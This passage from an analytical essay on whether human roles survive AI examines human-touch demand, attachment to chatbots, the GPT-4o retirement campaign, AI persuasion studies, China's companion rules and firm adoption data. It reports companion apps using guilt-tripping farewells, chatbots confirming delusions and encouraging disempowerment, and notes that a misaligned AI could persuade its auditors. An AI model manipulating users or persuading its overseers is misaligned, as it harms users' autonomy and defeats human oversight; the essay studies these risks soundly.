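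A preference for work labelled as human lasts only as long as people can trust the label. Suppose readers will pay $10 extra for a story by a person but cannot tell it from a machine's. If machines write half of the stories sold as human, a reader who knows this should pay only $5 extra. Writers then earn less for the same work and some quit, which lowers the human share and the premium again. Sellers already have a reason to make machine work seem human. Logg and colleagues observe that companies selling algorithmic advice often go to great lengths to present it as human. The clothing service Stitch Fix, for example, combined algorithms with human stylists and put a personal note from a stylist in every box.

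Live services such as concerts and haircuts are safer from displacement by AI because customers can see that a human is providing them, at least until robots can pass for people. The preference for humans is therefore likely to last longer for nurses and stage musicians than for illustrators, translators and others whose customers only see a file.

### Demand for the human touch

Some economists expect this demand to keep many people in work even if machines can do everything. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington, argues that music already shows this demand. Anyone can hear the greatest performances ever recorded for almost nothing, yet bars all over the United States pay bands to play, including terrible ones. On an EIG podcast he added that machines have been able to play the piano for 130 years and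 hotels still hire pianists. These examples are better evidence than survey answers because bars and hotels are actually paying for humans who cost more than the machine and often play worse.

The same history is also a warning, because musicians no longer play during film screenings, as Ozimek mentions, although their trade campaigned against recorded sound. Cinema audiences came for the film, and too few of them would pay for an orchestra once the soundtrack included the music. Musicians kept their work where the audience came to see them, but not where the music was part of something else.

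In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call the surviving jobs "nostalgic jobs", in which employers hire people merely for being human, although machines could do the work better and more cheaply. They argue that for most other work, the cost of the machine sets a ceiling on the human wage, and labour becomes economically redundant when that ceiling falls below what a person needs to live on. The ceiling does not apply to nostalgic jobs because no machine can supply what the customer is paying for. Alex Imas is more optimistic about how many such jobs there could be. In *What will be scarce?* he predicts that a growing share of spending will go to a "relational sector", where part of a good's value comes from its human provider, and that workers will move there as they once moved from farms to factories and offices.

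Whether the sector grows or shrinks depends largely on how readily buyers switch to machine goods as these become relatively cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution and write it σ. If p is the price of human goods divided by the price of machine goods, then in the standard model the ratio of human goods to machine goods that people buy is proportional to p^(−σ). Spending is quantity times price, so the ratio of spending is proportional to p^(1−σ).

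Suppose machine goods become so much cheaper that the relative price of human goods rises 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of spending on human goods to spending on machine goods rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. If σ is 2, the ratio changes by a factor of 100^(−1), so it falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. The table starts from an economy in which people spend 10 per cent of their money on human goods.

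| σ | Spending ratio is multiplied by | Share of spending on human goods afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

If wages and total spending in dollars stay the same, hours of human work change in the same proportion as the last column. They would rise about fivefold at σ = 0.5 and fall by about 99 per cent at σ = 2. The same formula can therefore produce either the hopeful or the gloomy forecast with only a modest change in σ.

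Nobody knows σ for a human therapist against an equally good machine, and there is no reason to expect σ to be the same across the economy. It is probably low for live music and funerals, high for anything people buy without seeing who made it, and higher still when one firm buys from another, because a haulage company has no reason to care whether a person planned its routes. This is consistent with Friis and Riley's results, in which people would hardly give up human workers at any price in a small group of occupations, but would accept machines in a large group if the service were better or cheaper.

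Another assumption in the model is that people divide their spending the same way however rich they are. If human service is a luxury, as it has often been, growing wealth would raise its share above the figures in the table. But being a luxury offers limited protection against cheaper substitutes. A commenter on EIG's essay points out that people buy more Swiss watches when they have more money, yet cheaper substitutes still hit the Swiss watch industry hard.

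### Who pays, and who decides

Even a strong preference for humans creates jobs only if the people who hold it have money. Most people today earn their money by working, often in jobs that the public would be happy to automate. If those wages collapse, so does the demand for human musicians and carers, unless the former workers have another income.

If ten people owned all the machines in a town of 1,000 adults, and each employed 20 people full time as cooks, tutors, nurses and musicians because they enjoyed human company, there would be 200 jobs for 990 people. The other 790 could sing and cook for one another, but they would have to buy food, electricity and housing from the owners and would have little to sell that the owners still wanted. Competition would also push down wages for the 200 jobs. A reader's comment under Imas's essay makes this objection and calls the result a feudal economy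 of relational labour. To employ everybody at good wages, each owner would have to hire 99 people and continue to want that many.

Redistribution could close this gap. Korinek and Juelfs argue that if labour becomes redundant, widely shared ownership of capital or generous benefits will be essential to avoid mass misery, and that a society with such productive machines could easily afford them. People with a basic income could then pay for each other's concerts and care. But their livelihoods would depend on a political decision to keep paying them rather than on the preference for humans.

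The other gap would remain even if everyone had money. A preference for human services mostly preserves jobs that the machine economy can do without, so those jobs give people very little control over society. Electricians have leverage because data centres need human hands to keep running. Pianists and priests would have hardly any, because a strike by either would not interrupt power stations, chip factories or servers.

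The exception is a preference about who makes decisions. Administrative law judges and hearing officers had a repugnance score of 5.62 in Friis and Riley's survey, close to that of therapists. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes preference limits on automation, where people like a process without machines, from moral limits, where they believe a task requires a human's moral judgement. Moral limits could slow the displacement of humans from decisions, and perhaps from control, if people insisted on them in courts, ministries and armies. They might also be satisfied too easily. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' later studies accepted an algorithm once they could adjust it a little, and a public that wants a human judge may accept one who signs what the software drafts. A court could check for this by publishing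 how often its judges depart from the draft, and how often a higher court agrees with them when they do.

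## Checking whether emotional attachment favours humans or machines

Emotional attachment ties people to particular others. A child wants her own mother, while a customer who likes human waiters will usually accept a different waiter tomorrow. Attachment might therefore prevent displacement in cases where a lower price would overcome a preference for human service.

The hopeful argument is that evolution made people bond with their children, partners and friends, and no advance in technology will remove that tendency. On this view, people will refuse to give the role of parent, spouse or friend to a machine, however well it performs.

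The argument depends on a premise that its supporters seldom state, that people bond only with people. This is false, since people also bond with their dogs. But most dog owners still marry and have children, so a bond with something that isn't human can exist alongside human bonds. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how many people become attached to it and whether they then see less of each other. It also matters what the bond lets the AI influence, because an AI, unlike a dog, can advise someone to leave their spouse.

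### How many people bond with AI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI looked for exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so the estimate would be roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that it could change materially, because these signs are so rare that small differences in how they are detected have a large effect on the result.

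A survey of Chinese children points to a much larger share. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots amid emotional dependency* (2026), the China Youth and Children Research Center questioned more than 8,500 minors in 2025. Over 60 per cent had used AI, and over 20 per cent said they wanted to talk only to AI.

That is more than 130 times OpenAI's figure, but the two measure different things in different populations. A teenager can agree with the survey statement after a bad week at school and still spend every afternoon with friends. OpenAI counted only users whose messages in a particular week showed signs of attachment, so it would miss people who are attached but don't write about it. The true share of people with a strong bond probably lies in the wide range between the two figures.

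Heavy attachment therefore seems to be confined to a minority for now, which is evidence against the claim that AI is already replacing friends and spouses on a large scale. These figures are weaker evidence about the future, since they describe products that are only a few years old.

### Whether chatbots crowd out other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of the effects of regular use, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each of the nine groups combined one way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject the participant liked).

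Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use. People whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more often, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot caused none of it.

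Participants' average dependence on the chatbot was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Over the four weeks they became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause of either change.

For the same amount of use, people in the trial who had the engaging voice were less dependent than those using text, and personal conversations led to less dependence than open-ended ones. A warm manner doesn't seem to be enough to create dependence, at least over a month at about five minutes a day. The trial is weaker evidence about people who seek out an artificial partner, since 71.5 per cent of the participants had never used a companion chatbot.

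Bonds with AI may add to human bonds without replacing them. To settle the question, researchers would have to give AI companions to a random half of a large group, withhold them from the other half for a year or more, and compare how much time each half spent with friends and family.

### Companies can adjust the bond

The strength of a person's bond with an AI depends partly on the company that sells the AI. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.ai, respond when a user says goodbye. These apps offer artificial friends, partners or confidants. An AI model played the user in 1,200 short conversations, each ending in a farewell, and the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative in 37 per cent of them. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving,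 while others hinted at something the user would miss.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative farewells from AI companions increased chat activity after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also became more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. This gives companies some reason to hold back, but they may just switch to farewells that rely on curiosity, which annoy people less.

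Companies can also weaken users' attachment to a chatbot by updating its software, which they can't do to parents' love for their children. OpenAI estimated that retraining cut the replies that fell short of its own standard by about 80 per cent in conversations about emotional reliance. It now trains its models to encourage users to spend time with other people.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

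Users who are attached to an AI system might form a constituency against switching it off. The best test so far is GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched in May 2024 that many users found warmer than its successors.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users protested at once, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a report in Wired, over 33 per cent of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 per cent as a companion.

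OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Over 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and fans in China wrote to OpenAI's investors, but this time the company did not give way. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal’, sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that OpenAI explained the removal by saying only about 0.1 per cent of users still used the model. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was because it counts free users, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it.

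The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. On 7 October a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could keep it without the company's help. Developers can still reach some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a technology and marketing blog, gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access too.

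The protesters won a delay of about six months, and only for paying users. This is some evidence that emotional bonds won't make AI systems impossible to retire. But OpenAI had newer models to offer and little commercial reason to keep the old one. If a government ordered a company to withdraw its most profitable model, the company and its attached users would both want to keep it.

The demand for the weights is more worrying than the demand to keep the service. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and nobody can recall all the copies. Publishing the weights of an outdated chatbot would do little harm, but publishing those of a dangerous system would make Butler's test impossible to pass.

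### Keeping the role and handing over the judgement

People can also keep all their human relationships but let AI make the decisions in them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers had AI models classify and summarise the conversations to protect privacy.

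By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. A transcript rarely reveals somebody's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each conversation from none to severe on three scales:

- Reality distortion is severe when the AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or makes up information.
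- Value judgement distortion is severe when the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion is severe when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The other two kinds each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

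Strong attachment was associated with more potential for disempowerment and more signs that it had actually occurred. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, though some treated it as a spouse, with a name and an anniversary. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and received exact wording, emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. A man who courts someone this way still has the relationship but, like the doctors in the invented hospital, no longer makes many of the decisions.

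In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. They were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Some of those users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt the words weren't theirs.

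In these conversations, people voluntarily gave up part of their role in the matters closest to them. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, which assumes that people will defend that role. A company that trained its models on such ratings could encourage people to give up more of it. This isn't inevitable, since in a test on 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies.

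The percentages are rough because an AI model scored the conversations. Its scores were within one level of human raters' over 95 per cent of the time, but one level is a large step on a four-level scale. Asking for advice is also normal, and nobody has measured how often human friends confirm each other's delusions or write each other's break-up messages, so it is hard to say how much worse the chatbot is. The rate of potential disempowerment in conversations that users rated rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

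### Preferences that a conversation can change

Innate bonds and moral objections protect human roles only as long as people act on them, so that protection is weaker if AI can talk people out of their views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each type of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it.

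| Human persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising firm increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

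AI seems to be more persuasive because it produces more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It is unusual for such limits to remove a machine's whole advantage. Persuasion depended on how many factual claims a persuader made, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

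When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore a modest threat to a settled preference. None of the experiments tried to change how people feel about AI or their families.

But someone who talks to a companion every evening has hundreds of conversations with it a year, and nobody knows whether the small lasting effects add up. The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the people they persuaded, whereas a companion would have the user's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors, which bears on the risk of sudden takeover. Auditors' attachment to their families wouldn't protect them from being persuaded by a bad argument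 made up of 37 plausible claims.

### China's rules on artificial companions

Governments can limit designs that encourage dependence, and China has gone further than most. Its rules on human-like AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) links them to concern about harm abroad, since Chinese policy discussions often cited the Character.ai case. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, or please users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Apps must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and warn those who show signs of dependence. The rules also ban designs that make it hard to end a conversation, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*,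 a Turkish article based on Bloomberg's reporting. This ban would cover many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

Some of these measures look weak. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after two hours of use would rarely have reached anyone in it. Telling people they are talking to a machine won't help those who already know this and are attached anyway. The power to close a service matters much more than the fines, most of which run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Even the maximum of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, is trivial for a large company.

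The scope of the rules may be a bigger difficulty. Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*, a law firm's summary, lists work assistants and question-answering services as exempt if they don't involve continuous emotional interaction. But GPT-4o was a general assistant, and so is Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that most attached users had bonded with Claude itself rather than with a character they had invented. A regulator would have to decide when an assistant has become a companion, and the answer may differ for two users of the same product.

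Even so, ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen, on the day the rules took effect. Many of their users moved to other apps, and ByteDance gave its users three months to transfer their data to a sister app. Heavy users objected to the rules, as GPT-4o's admirers had objected to its removal, and had no more success. Both groups were small. A government would find it harder to overrule heavy users if the fifth of Chinese minors who say they would rather talk only to AI still felt that way as adults.

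## Measuring how much institutions delay the use of AI

ByteDance and Alibaba ended their chatbots' companion features in a day. Organisations usually take much longer to start using a technology than to stop, because they have to choose it, pay for it, learn it and rearrange their work around it, sometimes after waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this institutional delay more than on any other, and there are better figures for it than for the delays caused by biology, preference or attachment.

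### Speed limits at every stage

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a separate speed limit for each of their four stages. Invention slows when researchers lack suitable hardware or crowd around fashionable ideas, as they did during the decades when they neglected neural networks. The limit on invention matters least to their argument, which allows for methods that improve arbitrarily fast.

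Innovation is slow because a reliable product is much harder to build than an impressive demonstration. An assistant that books the right flight nine times out of ten would make a good demonstration, but few travellers would pay for it. Developers also need knowledge that organisations have never written down, so they may have to learn it separately in each industry or even in each firm. Test scores tend to be a poor guide to how much of this work remains. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law, but a lawyer preparing a court filing has to choose a strategy that experts could disagree about.

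Adoption takes time even when the product is free, because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Diffusion is the least predictable stage. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* separates how long individuals take to learn a tool from how long organisations and legislatures take to agree on a change. Individuals learn slowly but fairly predictably, while agreement may take decades. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

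Narayanan and Kapoor find these limits reassuring partly because they think the limits are strictest where mistakes would do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these tools use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they might be used. Regulators enforce some of this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI. If the pattern holds, people will see how AI fails at tasks like writing advertisements long before theyrely on it for decisions as serious as prison sentences.

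But the same list shows that the delay may do little to protect human judgement. A judge who always follows a simple formula when deciding who gets bail has handed over the decision as completely as one who follows the newest model. Courts and welfare offices can be slow to adopt sophisticated methods while crude ones already make decisions that people used to make.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people should change their opinion of the thesis based on evidence about how quickly organisations change what they do, not because a new model is disappointing or a breakthrough. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This affects how to estimate risk. If someone gives their view a 70 per cent chance of being right, and expects 20 years of delay if it is right and two years if it isn't, the average delay is 14.6 years.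 It is better to work out the risk in each case and weight the results than to plan for that average, because neither view predicts it.

Their essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. This is a large gap for anyone estimating catastrophic risk, and evidence about hospitals and insurers can't fill it.

### Electric motors, sepsis alerts and driverless cars

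The main historical case in the essay comes from the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which brought large gains but required new buildings, new ways of supervising work, and different hiring and training. Firms in many industries had to discover this by trial and error.

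This is good evidence that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity, but weaker evidence of how long people stay in charge, because a factory could depend on its electricity supply long before electricity made it more productive. Similarly, an insurer's staff might follow a chatbot's advice on claims for years without the insurer's profits improving. If so, humans would lose control of decisions well before economists saw a change in the productivity figures.

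Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, is a mixed example for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why hospitals are right to be slow to adopt complex models. But hospitals were already using the tool when researchers found out how badly it worked, so caution had not kept it from patients.

Self-driving cars are the strongest case for thinking that delay caused by regulation can protect people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which they say has a strong safety culture, with Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. Cruise lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, although four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are too few to establish that.

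Regulators had advantages with driverless cars that they will often lack elsewhere. The cars are easy to see, crashes are easy to recognise, and companies need permission to use the road. An official can ask a chatbot which applications to reject without any such permission, and a bad rejection is hard to tell from a good one. Licensing can therefore delay displacement in work that already requires a licence or an approved device, but it does little to limit the use of AI for advice.

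### How many organisations use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Tran (2026) reports that the share using AI was 22 per cent at the end of July 2026, up 4 percentage points since the start of the year. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the same survey, shows that the share rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

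Other surveys produce much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. The table combines Allen's figures with newer ones from the Census Bureau. The programmer Simon Willison calculated the figure for large firms, an average of six surveys, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

| Measure | Date | Share |
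|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US firms using AI | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees using AI | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers using generative AI at work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| US workforce employed by firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Much of the difference comes from whether each survey counts firms or workers. About 95 per cent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 per cent of the workforce. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 per cent of firms and employ 56 per cent of the workforce. If one large bank adopts AI, the share of firms using AI barely changes, though 100,000 workers may be affected.

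The question's wording matters almost as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and in September of that year just under 10 per cent of firms said yes. The broader question raised the figure to over 17 per cent within weeks. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes to measurement most of the puzzling gap between AI use by workers and by firms. In October 2026 an executive order led the Census Bureau to change the wording again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The share was 24.2 and then 25.0 per cent in the first two surveys after the change, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

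A much larger share of individuals than of firms used AI. The share of workers using generative AI rose by almost 10 points in the year to November 2025. But the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) puts that share at only about 43 per cent in September 2026, so its growth may have slowed while the share of firms using AI grew by two fifths. The gap between organisations and the people who work in them will not necessarily keep widening.

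If the share of firms using AI kept rising at the past year's rate of about 8 percentage points a year, it would pass half in late 2029 and 90 per cent in 2034. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would reach half around the end of 2028 and 90 per cent in 2033. Both forecasts rest on only eleven months of data, but they suggest that basic use could become nearly universal within about a decade.

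Deep use is much further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from about 117,000 businesses, around a tenth of those the Census Bureau contacted. It finds that 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help people with their tasks, and of the firms that replace tasks, 71 per cent replace only a small number. AI had led to job cuts in 2 per cent of firms, according to the paper's abstract.

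Executives report similarly shallow use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent.

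In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share reporting any contribution from AI to their organisation's operating profit had hardly changed in a year. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which summarises the survey, adds that only 12 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions) in IT, and 3 per cent in manufacturing. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and its respondents may not be typical, but any resulting bias would more likely overstate use than understate it.

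So far, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on displacement from work, which has been slow even where AI is common, but it supports them less clearly on safety-critical fields. In the survey that ended on 4 October, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI, above the average for all businesses. Some of this use is help with paperwork, and nursing homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. But doctors also use AI to find medical research, and a tool that does this can influence treatment without counting as a medical device.

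### Telling refusal from unreadiness

Low adoption can mean that people reject AI, that it can't yet do the job, or that the organisation needs time to reorganise. These causes can produce the same adoption rate today, but the delays differ greatly in length. If AI can't yet do the job, that obstacle ends when the tools improve. Reorganisation may take years longer, though probably fewer if AI can help with it. People who reject AI on principle can continue to do so however much it improves.

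The reasons firms give for not using AI point mostly to unreadiness. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56 per cent of US firms did not plan to use AI within six months, and another 22 per cent were unsure. North Carolina firms with no such plans most often said that AI was "not applicable" to their business. The next most common reason was that they did not know what AI could do. A roofer who says AI is not applicable may be right about today's AI, or may never have considered using it for estimates and invoices. Either way, he has not refused it on principle, and a better product could change his mind.

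People's stated reasons for not using AI are weak evidence, because they may not know what would persuade them. A better test would compare new and old firms in the same trade before and after a tool becomes clearly good enough for the work. New firms have no old routines to dismantle, so different causes of low adoption would produce different patterns across the two groups.

| Cause of low adoption | New firms once the tool is good enough | Old firms once the tool is good enough |
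|---|---|---|
| The tool did not work | Adopt quickly | Adopt quickly |
| Reorganisation takes time | Adopt quickly | Adopt years later |
| Customers or the law reject AI | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |

Resistance from staff is harder to identify. New firms can hire people who don't object to AI, so resistance would make old firms lag behind new ones, just as slow reorganisation would. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by giving a random half of the old firms free expert help with reorganising. If the help made no difference, the obstacle would probably be the staff or the managers.

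Nobody seems to have run this test, but there is some indirect evidence. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms. Allen cites research showing that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. In Willison's averages, firms with one to four employees used AI slightly more than those with five to nine. These findings are consistent with slow reorganisation, but young and very small firms may also be more common in industries where AI is useful, such as software and consulting.

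Firms seem able to start using AI roughly when they expect to, which suggests that reorganisation hardly delays first use. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported by TechInformed, over 20 per cent of firms expected in the fourth quarter of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent turned out to be. Reorganisation probably delays the next step more, from occasional use to rebuilding the business around AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 2,473 small businesses surveyed, all of which had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

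Today's adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of how long institutions would delay AI. They mostly measure how useful current AI is to small businesses and how much the owners know about it. Limited usefulness and owners' lack of knowledge are unlikely to hold back AI that can do most of the work and explain itself to the owner. The remaining delay would come from the time it takes to reorganise and from deliberate refusal. Licensing rules are already part of that refusal, and new bans and strikes could add to it.

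### Whether AI could shorten the delay

Critics of the comparison with electricity point out that a dynamo could not redesign a factory, whereas an AI system able to use a computer like an employee could read the manuals, move the data, write the missing software and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a small example of one kind of delay ending quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, hardly anyone used them. This had looked like slow human learning, but use rose dramatically once OpenAI changed the default so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically.

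OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit AI into their operations. The need for these engineers today supports the view that adoption is hard, but much of their work is programming, which AI is already good at. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code.

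AI can't easily supply consent. A capable system might draft a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but the board, the insurer and the union would still have to accept them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between learning and agreement, and AI will probably save institutions a great deal of time on learning but much less on agreement, unless the people who must agree start relying on AI to tell them what to accept.

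New firms can avoid some of those negotiations. Suppose AI-based newcomers have 1 per cent of the sales in some trade and double their share each year. After six years they would have 64 per cent, even if no existing firm had changed anything. This could happen fairly easily in translation or bookkeeping. In banking or medicine the newcomers would first need licences, and in government they cannot enter at all, since nobody can set up a competing tax office, for example. Institutional delay is therefore likely to last longest in the state. This is somewhat reassuring because the state has the most control over society, but a ministry can still buy its advice from a firm that adopted AI years earlier.

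A deeper objection is that earlier technologies never replaced the people who adopted them. Electricity changed the work of factory owners and managers, but they still ran the factories. According to oliviahelens, past technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI can replace human thinking. If so, the 40 years that electrification took show how quickly people can reorganise, but not how quickly AI could.

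She offers chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, which he believed could beat the computer alone. By about 2013, she argues, the human on such a team had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human can add almost nothing in chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. She replies that protein structure prediction does not depend on speed, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold raised accuracy there from about 40 per cent to about 90 per cent.

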